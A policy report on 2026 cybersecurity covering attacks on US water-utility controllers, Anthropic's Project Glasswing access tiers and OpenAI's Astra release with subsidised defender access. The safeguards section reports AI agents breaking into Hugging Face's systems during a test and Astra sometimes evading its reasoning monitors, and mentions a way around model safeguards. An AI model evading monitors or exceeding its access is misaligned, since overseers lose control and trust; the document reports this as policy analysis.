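Attackers exploit few known flaws. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025, and attackers had exploited about 1.4 percent of them, according to VulnCheck figures in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), from the French technology site Clubic. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The increase includes flaws that makers of widely used software found through Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

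The 1.4 percent figure has barely changed, but 1.4 percent of 100,000 flaws is about 1,400, more than double the number that the same share gives for 2025. The figure also covers only attacks that someone noticed. A large company can pay analysts to pick out the dangerous flaws and patch those first. The US cyber agency CISA publishes a free list of flaws under attack, which helps everyone else decide what to patch first, but an organization can use it only if somebody there knows what software it runs.

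## The 2026 attacks on American water systems

In late July 2026, hackers got into the controls of American water utilities over the open internet. They targeted programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run pumps, open valves and dose chemicals. They often got in because the equipment had a factory password or none at all, and a patch does not protect a device that anyone can log in to.

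### Two days in Minnesota and the weeks after

On July 26 and 27, hackers targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to LevelBlue's *Review of the July 2026 Cyberattacks Against U.S. Water and Wastewater Systems* (2026). Braham, a town of about 1,700, had the clearest disruption. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that a pump at the town's treatment plant stopped working. The town drew on water from a storage tank and asked residents to use less, and workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by running the pump manually.

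Most of the other towns suffered less harm. Plymouth lost cellular contact with two water towers and several sewage pumping stations but kept its water and sewer services running. According to Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026), Minnesota's IT agency called a system "impacted" if investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not anyone's water was affected.

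By July 30, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), by the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates drinking water. Michigan found nine affected systems. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* raised the number of states to at least 12, citing unnamed sources.

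CISA gave the first national figure in late August. It had seen hackers target more than 100 internet-exposed water-sector systems during July, most commonly through controllers connected directly to a cellular modem, according to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026). One utility can have several exposed systems, so the number of utilities may be lower than the 100 reported in some headlines. Even 100 separate utilities would be about one in 1,500 of the roughly 152,000 public water systems in the United States.

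The attackers changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, which locked operators out. The FBI and EPA received reports of flooding and lost water pressure. A loss of pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. In Clayton County, Georgia, a pumping station failed in the middle of the night and officials briefly told people to boil their water. The utility there serves about 300,000 people, according to Al Habtoor Research Centre's *Iran's Water Signal*.

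No one has reported contaminated drinking water. CISA found that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). That is fair for the country as a whole, though it may not be for Braham. The damage stayed small largely because operators could still run their plants by hand. CISA's July 30 alert (2026) mentioned "sustained manual operations," which must be hard to keep up at a utility with only one or two operators. No public estimate of the total cost exists. Utilities had to pay for the extra work and repairs, and they will probably pass much of that cost on to their customers.

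### Iran is the main suspect

In a warning on April 7, the EPA (2026) and other federal agencies blamed hackers affiliated with Iran for an earlier campaign against American water systems and other infrastructure. The United States had been at war with Iran since February 28. The agencies updated the warning on July 22, four days before the Minnesota attacks.

Intelligence officials thought Iran was probably responsible for the July attacks, but their agencies had not reached a definite conclusion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). President Trump blamed Minnesota's government instead. McLaughlin reported on August 12 that the US government had not officially named a culprit. Eight days later, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) still described Iranian involvement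 as suspected.

McLaughlin also found that no Iranian group had taken credit. But *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that CyberAv3ngers, the group linked to the 2023 attack in Aliquippa, claimed responsibility. The claim is weak evidence because such groups gain from looking powerful, and CSIS notes that Iranian hackers may exaggerate their successes.

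Many groups can log in to an unprotected controller, so the method doesn't show who carried out the July attacks. LevelBlue points out that the July attackers hit different Rockwell models from those hit in the earlier campaign. On July 23, someone also got into the drinking water controls of Saint-Noël, a small community in Quebec, and a pro-Russian group claimed responsibility.

The attackers probably weren't after money, as there are no reports of ransom demands. In the break-even rule for attacks, the payoff V can also be publicity. CSIS argues that Iran's cyber operations aim mainly to spread fear, and trouble with a small town's water supply can make national news. Having little money therefore doesn't protect a small water utility from attackers who want publicity, though it gives a small firm some protection against extortionists.

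### AI use suggested but not shown

There is no public evidence that the July attackers used AI. The FBI and EPA didn't mention AI in their alert. LevelBlue found no public evidence of a zero-day, and an attacker who can log in with a factory password doesn't need an exploit.

The scale of the attacks isn't evidence of AI use either. LevelBlue notes that CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 controllers and operator screens in a campaign that began in November 2023, when AI models were much worse at hacking. Attackers targeted 100 or more systems in July 2026, which is not a huge increase, although the later attacks came faster.

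The suggestion that AI was involved comes partly from a warning about other equipment. On August 19, the NSA (2026) and other agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers. The FBI had seen the July attackers only on Rockwell controllers. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* conflated the two, describing the scripts' target as a device that had played a key role in the water attacks. Programmable logic controllers in general did play that role, but no one has shown that the Siemens ones did.

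The Siemens warning is still good evidence that AI helps people attack industrial equipment. In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA wrote that AI had dramatically reduced the skill and time needed to write working attack scripts. They judged the activity to be mostly reconnaissance and preparation.

Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, reported that researchers at the security company Forescout used Anthropic's Claude to adapt an exploit from one WAGO controller model to another. The work took hours, cost hundreds of dollars and left the device unusable. That might still be a success for an attacker whose goal was sabotage rather than extortion.

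On current evidence, the July attacks show how exposed water equipment was, but not that AI has made small utilities easier to attack.

### Why the controllers were online

Much of this equipment is decades old and hard to update. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, told McLaughlin that the manufacturer has to certify each fix, that installing it may require taking the plant offline, and that sometimes no fix exists. A town council also has little reason to replace a controller that still runs its pump.

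Utilities connect such equipment to the internet mostly to save labor. Wells, towers and pumping stations can be miles apart, and a cellular modem lets one person check on all of them without driving to each one. Cavendish, Vermont, has two operators for its water and wastewater. One of them told McLaughlin it was scary to be "the only door" between the Iranians and the town's water.

Some operators choose not to use remote access. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association kept it out of his system because securing and updating it would take too much time, money and expertise. This is a sensible choice for a small utility, but it means someone has to visit the equipment more often.

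The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that many small and medium-sized utilities leave the setup to contractors, some of whom use default or weak passwords. The FBI and EPA found that outside companies had provided similar network setups to several victims. An attacker who gets into one such system may be able to get into the others the same way. CISA warned that contractors and equipment suppliers may have installed modems that don't appear in any records, so a utility may not know it is exposed.

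The contractor can often prevent the harm at the lowest cost, because it can change its standard setup once and protect every future customer, while each utility would have to discover the problem for itself. Contractors can also be targets. Micro-Comm, a supplier to the water sector, had a data breach and advised customers to change their passwords as a precaution, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US water sector hack raises concerns over Iran-linked cyberattacks*. Nobody has publicly shown that the breach led to any of the July attacks.

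Security is harder to pay for in small towns because fewer people share the cost through their water rates. If a basic monitoring service cost $20,000 a year (an invented figure), Braham would have to collect about $12 per resident, and Clayton County about 7 cents. Even if Clayton County's larger network made the service ten times as expensive, it would cost only 67 cents per resident. Local officials also have to answer to residents for rate increases, and the same money is needed to fix leaking pipes.

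Poverty is only part of the explanation. CISA found that the attackers targeted utilities of all sizes, and it advised even those with mature security programs to check for forgotten connections. Clayton County's utility is not tiny. Changing a factory password costs little, so many utilities probably lacked knowledge or attention more than money.

### The dispute over minimum standards

In March 2023, EPA told states to check cybersecurity during their existing inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and water industry groups joined them. The challengers objected to how EPA had imposed the requirement and to its cost to small systems. A federal appeals court suspended the requirement that July, and EPA withdrew it in October.

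Supporters of a mandate can point out that advice had already failed. The EPA urged utilities to take basic precautions in March 2026, and federal agencies repeated the warning in April and July, yet many controllers were still connected to the internet when the attacks happened. Competition doesn't push utilities to improve their security either, because households can't switch to a safer water company.

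Inspections under the 2023 requirement might well have found some of the exposed controllers. States generally inspect community water systems every three years, so most would have had an inspection by July 2026. Questions about remote access would have prompted some utilities to change a password or disconnect a modem. But inspectors who know about pumps and water chemistry may know little about computer networks, and their questions would not have uncovered a modem that nobody at the utility knew about.

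Opponents have a good argument about towns like Braham. The residents whom the rule is supposed to protect would end up paying any fine. Nather observed that poor organizations do the minimum to satisfy the auditor, and a utility could likewise pass an inspection with a written plan that no one has time to follow. Braham's mayor, Nate George, told The Washington Post that states require local governments to make upgrades without funding the upgrades or their maintenance.

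Small utilities that are exempt from security rules still pay when someone attacks them. A rule could start with the cheapest steps, such as changing factory passwords and taking controllers off the open internet, and provide for someone to help utilities that have no one to do the work. Given how much coaching has helped water utilities finish security programs, such help might matter more than the threat of a fine. Rules for contractors would also address a weakness that neither inspections nor money for utilities would fix directly.

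The water industry accepts minimum standards in principle. After the attacks, the American Water Works Association (AWWA, 2026) urged Congress to create an independent organization to write minimum cybersecurity requirements under EPA oversight. The American electricity industry already has a similar arrangement. People who run water plants probably know what a small plant can manage, but they also benefit from light requirements.

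AWWA also backs renewed federal grants and a bill that would add cybersecurity to a program of traveling advisers for rural water systems. It estimates that the critical needs of drinking water utilities will cost $2.1 trillion to $2.4 trillion over the next 25 years, so even utilities that take security seriously have many other things to pay for.

### What a different model release would have changed

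A stricter release decision would probably not have prevented the July attacks. They happened even though Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public since April. According to CSIS, some of the access that Iranian hackers have used dates back to January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic announced the model.

Giving defenders earlier access to AI models probably wouldn't have helped much more. A model could have helped Rockwell find flaws in its controllers, but the attackers didn't need flaws. It could also have helped a utility look for exposed equipment, but someone would still have had to drive to the pump, disconnect the modem and arrange a safer way to monitor it. The aid that OpenAI has since offered utilities also depends on their capacity to use it.

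Release decisions matter more for the attackers targeting Siemens controllers, since they use AI to write scripts. The agencies didn't name the model, and the scripts drew on public information, so an ordinary coding model may have been enough. A developer can block users who ask for such scripts on models it runs itself, but not on models people have downloaded.

AI could also become more important to attackers as utilities fix their passwords. Attackers would then need working exploits for old controllers, some of which will never be patched. Forescout tested AI's ability to adapt exploits. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is funding a project to train AI agents that protect water equipment in real time, McLaughlin reported. A small utility would still need someone to install such an agent and decide what it may do to a running plant.

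## Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing: early access for makers of widely used software

An AI developer can let the makers of widely used software search it for flaws before attackers have a similar model. Anthropic tried this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it kept from the public and offered through Project Glasswing to organizations whose software many others rely on. Decisions about releasing a model can't fix some other weaknesses, such as a water pump that still has its factory password.

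### From 50 organizations to open applications

The program began on April 7. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) names eleven partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to Claude Mythos to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Anthropic withheld the model from general release because no developer, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from using such a model for attacks.

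Anthropic then widened access in steps, which it described in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who could get access | What they received | Main conditions |
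|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | 11 partners and over 40 other organizations | Direct use of Mythos Preview, with up to $100 million in credits | Building or maintaining critical software |
| June 2 | About 150 more organizations in over 15 countries | Direct use of Mythos Preview | Meeting Anthropic's security requirements |
| August 21 | Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan | Scans of their own code by Mythos 5, with suggested patches | Paying for usage and having a person approve every patch |
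| October 6 | Security professionals, including some individuals | Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions, in three tiers | Vetting, and letting Anthropic retain data |
| October 8 | Open-source projects that sign up | Free, regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models | Checking the findings themselves |

The June group added organizations in power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these organizations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, far more than an attack on a 99-bed hospital like Fisher-Titus would. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also joined.

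In August Anthropic began letting companies use Mythos 5 to scan for flaws without giving them direct access to the model. A scan in Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but the company can't give Mythos 5 instructions and so can't ask it for an exploit. Anthropic also set up a fund with $35 million in credits for organizations that help open-source projects (whose code anyone may read and reuse) find and patch flaws.

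Since October, security staff have been able to apply for the tier of Anthropic's three-tier Cyber Verification Program that fits their work. The lowest tier covers tasks like monitoring and responding to attacks, and the middle tier covers simulated attacks and is open only to organizations, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). Glasswing members moved to the top tier. Anthropic's support site explains that independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for the lowest tier.

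Price was probably not the main obstacle for a mid-sized firm. Once the credits ran out, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written (a token is a word or part of one). A hypothetical scan that read 100 million tokens and wrote 10 million would cost $3,750. Paying someone to check the results could easily cost more.

### The case for starting with software makers

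In its May 22 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic argues that fixing flaws in its partners' code lowers the risk for everyone who relies on that code, by its estimate billions of people. In Varian's terms, searching for flaws in shared software is a best-shot problem, so it makes sense to give the best tool to whoever can search best. Ten thousand clinics with their own copies of the model would mostly find the same flaws in the same products, and they couldn't fix them.

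A clinic can benefit without doing anything if the company that makes its software also runs it. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious, and websites that use its service benefit as soon as it fixes those bugs. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, which normally updates itself. Other fixes, like the PHP patches, have to go through packagers, product makers and owners, and some are never installed.

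Publishing repairs can also increase the risk to organizations that install them late. Surnow, in *Who Pays?*, an analysis for CSIS, puts the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in attacks at 1.5 days in 2026, down from 2.3 years in 2018 and far shorter than most patch gaps. So far there is little sign of this harm from Glasswing. By November 9, the security company VulnCheck had traced 442 entries in the public catalog of known flaws to Anthropic, according to its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Attackers had exploited two of them, compared with the six or so expected at the usual rate of 1.4 percent. The numbers are small and many of the flaws are new, so the difference could be luck.

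A more certain burden is the extra work of installing patches. Palo Alto Networks, one of the partners, put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release, and its customers then had to install them. This is routine for a bank, but a town with one IT employee has to fit it around that person's other work.

### Choosing who gets access

In 2025, policy researchers proposed a framework called differential access for decisions like Anthropic's. A developer first judges how much a model could help attackers. If it couldn't help them much, the developer should promote access, for instance by publishing the model or subsidizing defenders who adopt it. For riskier models, the developer should manage access through tiers that grant more access as users prove who they are and how well they protect their accounts. For the most dangerous models, the developer should deny access by default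 and admit only a few defenders.

The developer then asks how many others depend on each defender, and whether that defender can use the model effectively and keep it from people who would misuse it.

| | Can use advanced AI safely | Can't do so yet |
|---|---|---|
| **Many others depend on it** | Operating system makers, cloud companies: high priority | Energy and water operators: high priority, with help |
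| **Few others depend on it** | Independent security researchers: second priority | Small businesses, the general public: restricted access |

Project Glasswing first gave early access to Claude Mythos to large software makers, then added infrastructure operators in June and individual researchers in October. Small businesses get only the protection that these groups pass on to them.

There are good reasons to give organizations below the security poverty line access last, because anyone who steals an account holder's password could use the model to write exploits, and these organizations are less able to prevent such theft. But requiring strong security excludes the organizations with the weakest defenses, and the framework's proponents acknowledged that tiered access could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders.

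The number of people who depend on an organization, such as Anthropic's figure of 100 million, measures how far harm would spread but is a poor guide to how badly each person would suffer or whether they have an alternative. For example, a rural hospital serves few people, but its patients may have to travel an hour to reach another one.

Under one of the framework's proposals, a trusted operator would use a highly capable model to test other organizations' defenses, so weak defenders would not need access to the model themselves. Surnow suggests a similar arrangement, called "security-as-a-service," for small and foreign firms. Neither arrangement includes repairs, so clients still need the absorptive capacity to fix the flaws that testing finds.

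### From flaws found to flaws fixed

Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software in about the first month. By October, Anthropic put the partners' verified findings at 129,000, according to the blog post *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around "legit" cyber use* (claudenews, 2026). Nobody has published how many of these the partners fixed. Outsiders can follow only Anthropic's own search of open-source software, which it tracks on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

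| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers responded | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

Not every report went through every stage. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without the outside check, in some cases because maintainers asked for everything. The steepest early drop reflects a backlog, since the outside firms have reviewed only 17 percent of the possible flaws. They confirmed 94 percent of the flaws they reviewed, but that figure includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

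VulnCheck counted far fewer fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity went through the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger and found 217 fixed flaws. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers and had not yet reported 193. Of the remaining entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

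VulnCheck counted 217 fixed flaws and Anthropic counted 629 because they used different definitions, according to *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick. VulnCheck counted ledger entries with the status "fixed," while Anthropic counted every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Anthropic's figure is probably closer to the truth, since VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. Both companies have an interest in the count, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model.

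Even 629 is only 12 percent of the reported flaws. Many reports were recent, with 4,613 of the ledger's entries appearing after September 8. The share was 6 percent in May (97 of 1,596), but part of the increase since then is due to a change in counting. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic stopped counting many duplicates in November. VulnCheck's best evidence that repairs have stalled is that the number of ledger entries marked as fixed rose by only 15 in the eight weeks to November 2.

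Since May, maintainers have released about 100 patches a month for flaws on the dashboard. At that pace, they would need almost four years to patch the 4,458 reported flaws that remain, even if Anthropic reported no new ones. They would need less time if many of the reports are wrong.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 published so far, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine hadn't been assessed yet. Maintainers also tend to rate the flaws as less serious than Claude does. In an analysis cited by KIberblick, Claude rated 91.5 percent of a set of findings as critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Sorting the real flaws from the rest takes hours of work, often by volunteers, and several maintainers asked Anthropic as early as May to slow down.

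AI can write patches too, but a person still has to check them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had a Claude model and a ChatGPT model try to repair six serious, complex flaws under varied conditions. The models seldom produced a complete fix. They often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take, and sometimes changed how the program behaved. Six hard flaws are a narrow test, and the researchers work for 1Password, a security company. Still, a faulty patch to software that millions of people use could do a lot of damage.

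Organizations fix flaws faster when they find them in their own code. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, using a weaker model than Mythos. The open-source count therefore covers the slowest part of Glasswing, and the program as a whole has probably fixed many more flaws than the 629 in that count. Still, Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that it hadn't "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk."

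### Systems that upstream repair misses

A search of shared code does not find flaws in software written for a single organization. Suppose a contractor built a town's permit system fifteen years ago. No other customer will find its flaws or share the cost of fixing them. The town could scan the system with Claude Security if it had an Enterprise plan and the source code, but the contractor may have kept the code or gone out of business. National governments can have the same problem on a larger scale. Developments Today's *Defensive AI is advancing, but access is uneven*, a summary of reporting by Rest of World, warns that commercial software may get patches quickly while customized systems fall behind.

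Repairs by software makers can't fix misconfiguration either, such as factory passwords left on water controllers. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, found that known AI-run campaigns relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. Of these, only unpatched systems involve flaws in code, and the maker has already released a fix for those. In May, Anthropic recommended basic precautions, such as a second proof of identity at login, because they help even when a patch is late.

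Finding a flaw in a product that its maker no longer supports may do more harm than leaving it undiscovered, because publishing the flaw shows attackers where to look and no patch will follow.

The share of attacks that exploit software flaws roughly limits how much upstream repair can help. Exploited flaws account for 31 percent of breaches in Verizon's data and 18 percent of ransomware attacks in Sophos's survey. If upstream repair eventually prevented half of those, and no attacker switched to another method, it would stop about 16 percent of the breaches or 9 percent of the ransomware attacks. That would be a large gain for a single program, but most breaches and ransomware attacks would still happen.

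### Small firms, competitors and foreign defenders

Surnow, a research intern at CSIS, expects the heaviest losses to fall on small and foreign firms. Large companies offer attackers more money but can afford the best protection, and for the first two months only about 50 organizations had Mythos Preview. Even if smaller firms later get a similar model, they may lack the money to run it and the people to act on what it finds. The insurance records support part of this forecast, since small firms' worst losses are a much larger share of their revenue. Whether attackers are turning toward small firms is still unclear.

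A small shop that uses a current browser and a hosted website probably gains from Glasswing without joining, because it gets most of its protection through products it already has. That argument is much weaker for a factory with an unsupported controller or a clinic that installs updates two months late.

Early access can also become a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and JPMorganChase competes with banks that Anthropic didn't admit. Surnow warns that security could become another barrier to entry for small and foreign firms, which could make markets more concentrated. Anthropic's plan to build Mythos 5 into its partners' products would spread the protection, but it would also send customers to those partners. Vetted outsiders could apply for direct access from October, so the formal advantage lasted about six months. The knowledge the partners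 gained in that time may be worth more than the formal advantage, and Anthropic has promised to publish only part of it.

Foreign defenders had less reliable access, for reasons only partly within Anthropic's control. On June 12 the US Commerce Department required a license before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a public version of the same model with safeguards that block most hacking-related work. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners. Fable 5 returned abroad on July 1 with tighter safeguards, but Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. According to the Korean summary, the same limit applied to its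 successor, Mythos 5.1, until October.

A repair to Firefox or Linux protects users even in countries without access to the model, so a clinic in Nairobi benefits as much as one in Ohio. A foreign company that writes software for its own country's hospitals is worse off, because it couldn't use Mythos to search its code for flaws and few American firms have any reason to search it instead. Woodward and Rogoyski compare a country in this position to a trailing-edge organization. They advise smaller countries to negotiate guaranteed access and to keep open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a fallback.

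### How long the head start lasted

On June 2, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027). In August, it said Glasswing had given defenders "a window of time" before similar models reached attackers.

Some competitors came close much sooner. In the Berkeley test of known vulnerabilities, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited about three-quarters as many as Mythos Preview. A rival's model doesn't end the head start if its developer also restricts access, but restrictions can fail. Surnow mentions reports of unauthorized use of Mythos, and the June 12 order reportedly came after someone found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models. If attackers used that method before Anthropic blocked it, they waited only about nine weeks.

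The release of an open-weight model is a clearer end point for early access, because the developer can't take the model back or monitor its use. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish it for download by July 27. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers compared it with leading American models whose safeguards the testers had switched off.

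| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Took full control of a browser component, out of 41 attempts at different flaws | 0 | 20 on average |
| Completed a simulated break-in to a weakly defended company network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

By late July, anyone with enough computing power could run a model that sometimes broke into a poorly protected network from start to finish, although it was still far behind at writing exploits for well-protected software. Companies with strong defenses still had a head start, but for organizations below the security poverty line it had ended after about three and a half months. Even that may overstate it, since the firewall campaign that AWS described had succeeded with ordinary commercial models before Glasswing began.

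Three and a half months left little time for repairs. In Anthropic's early results, maintainers needed an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw, and organizations then take a median of 43 days to install a patch everywhere. At that 57-day pace, only flaws reported by the end of May could have been fixed at half of all organizations by the time Kimi K3 was due for download. By May 22, Anthropic had sent fewer than a third of the reports it would count in November, and maintainers had patched 97 of the reported flaws. Most of the trailing edge is in the slower half of organizations, which would still have been installing patches.

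## GPT-6 Astra and Daybreak: release with subsidized access for small defenders

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos first to the makers of widely used software. OpenAI has offered AI models directly to a wider range of defenders, including small ones. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model it had rated "Critical" for hacking ability. The same day it pledged $1 billion to help organizations with few resources, such as water utilities, local governments and community banks, use its security tools. How much the pledge protects organizations below the security poverty line depends on whether they have anyone to use the tools.

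### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

The approach dates from February 2026, when OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber program. Both owners who want to fix flaws in their code and attackers who want to exploit them can ask a model to find those flaws, so a model that refuses such requests also obstructs honest security staff. Under the program, users who prove their identity get fewer refusals, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The company added $10 million in credits for defensive work.

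In April, a week after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations, OpenAI opened its program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves," so it wanted objective criteria for access, such as identity checks, that it could increasingly automate. It also argued that risk depends on who uses a model and how, as well as on what the model can do.

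Approved users in the highest tiers could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer requests and can analyze a program without its source code. If a contractor kept the source code of a town's permit system, the town could in principle still have the system examined this way, though repairing it would be harder.

OpenAI now calls this work Daybreak. Daybreak Blue uses OpenAI's general models for common defensive tasks, and Daybreak Red gives approved organizations specialized models for more sensitive work. About 2,000 organizations and workspaces had access by early September, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

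Identity checks are fairer to small defenders than a hand-picked list, but they confirm only that an applicant is a legitimate defender, not that it has the staff to repair anything. The 2,000 include security companies, defense organizations and law enforcement agencies, so the total is little evidence that small defenders have access.

### What the Critical rating means

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the company's ratings. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Without a person guiding it, a Critical model can either find zero-days and build working exploits for many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical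 model during development too.

Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. In one test, it found previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), in another test on 20 recently disclosed browser flaws, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which OpenAI was reporting to the maintainers.

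Both ratings concern targets with decent defenses. Much weaker models can already endanger organizations without such defenses, as the firewall campaign of early 2026 showed. A Critical rating is therefore a poor guide to how much danger a model adds for these organizations.

The framework also measures harm only by its total, regardless of who would be harmed or whether they could recover. OpenAI counts harm as "severe" only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

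If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, about 570,000 firms with $5 million in revenue would each have to lose $350,000 to reach it, and a loss that size would ruin many of them. The 69 to 76 deaths of Medicare patients that researchers attributed to six years of hospital ransomware are also far below the threshold. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its safeguards cover many lesser harms too. That is a sensible way to prioritize catastrophes, but a release could do a lot of damage to small organizations without counting as severe.

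### Safeguards at release

OpenAI announced on August 7 that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release by several weeks to strengthen its protections. It had already paused some training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test that didn't involve Astra.

The main protection against criminals is training the model to refuse. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests designed to trick models into helping with attacks, so about one in twelve still succeeded. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. OpenAI also runs separate programs that look for misuse and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

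Other safeguards are meant to keep Astra itself from taking unauthorized actions. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and can stop a task automatically. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and that it sometimes evaded monitors when testers told it to try.

These precautions also hinder defenders. OpenAI warned that the precautions would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security tasks, with Daybreak Blue users to follow. A town clerk whose task is stopped may give up, while a company with security engineers can find a workaround or ask for an exception.

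Attacks surged in October, a month after the release, but the timing doesn't show that Astra was involved, since attackers were using AI agents before it came out.

### What the billion dollars comes to

Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the pledge as credit against OpenAI's own products, not cash. OpenAI's announcement says in one place that the $1 billion includes training and technical support, and in another that all of it is subsidized access, so it is unclear how much human help the money includes. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* adds that OpenAI gave no list price, so outsiders can't tell what the credits are worth.

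OpenAI wants organizations to use the money within six months, by early March 2027. It hasn't said how many are eligible. The table shows what each would get if different numbers of organizations shared the billion equally.

| Organizations sharing the pledge | Amount for each |
|---|---|
| 2,000 (as many as had Daybreak access in early September) | $500,000 |
| 20,000 | $50,000 |
| 156,000 (all public water systems in the United States) | $6,410 |
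| 191,000 (those water systems and 35,000 local governments) | $5,236 |

The last row counts some towns twice, because they run their own water systems. But it leaves out power companies, banks, nonprofits, open-source projects and foreign organizations, all of which are or may become eligible. For example, OpenAI offered access to Ukraine's government in late September.

About $5,200 could still be useful. At the prices Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview, it would pay for one scan of the size described earlier, which cost $3,750. But the credits are unlikely to be split equally, because organizations have to apply, and those with security staff will find that easier. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying guarantees neither funding nor access to a model.

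Recipients also have to pay for some of the help. On September 10, OpenAI approved every verified American government body for Daybreak Blue at half the commercial price through 2028, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). A town would still have to pay $3,200 for service that normally costs $6,400.

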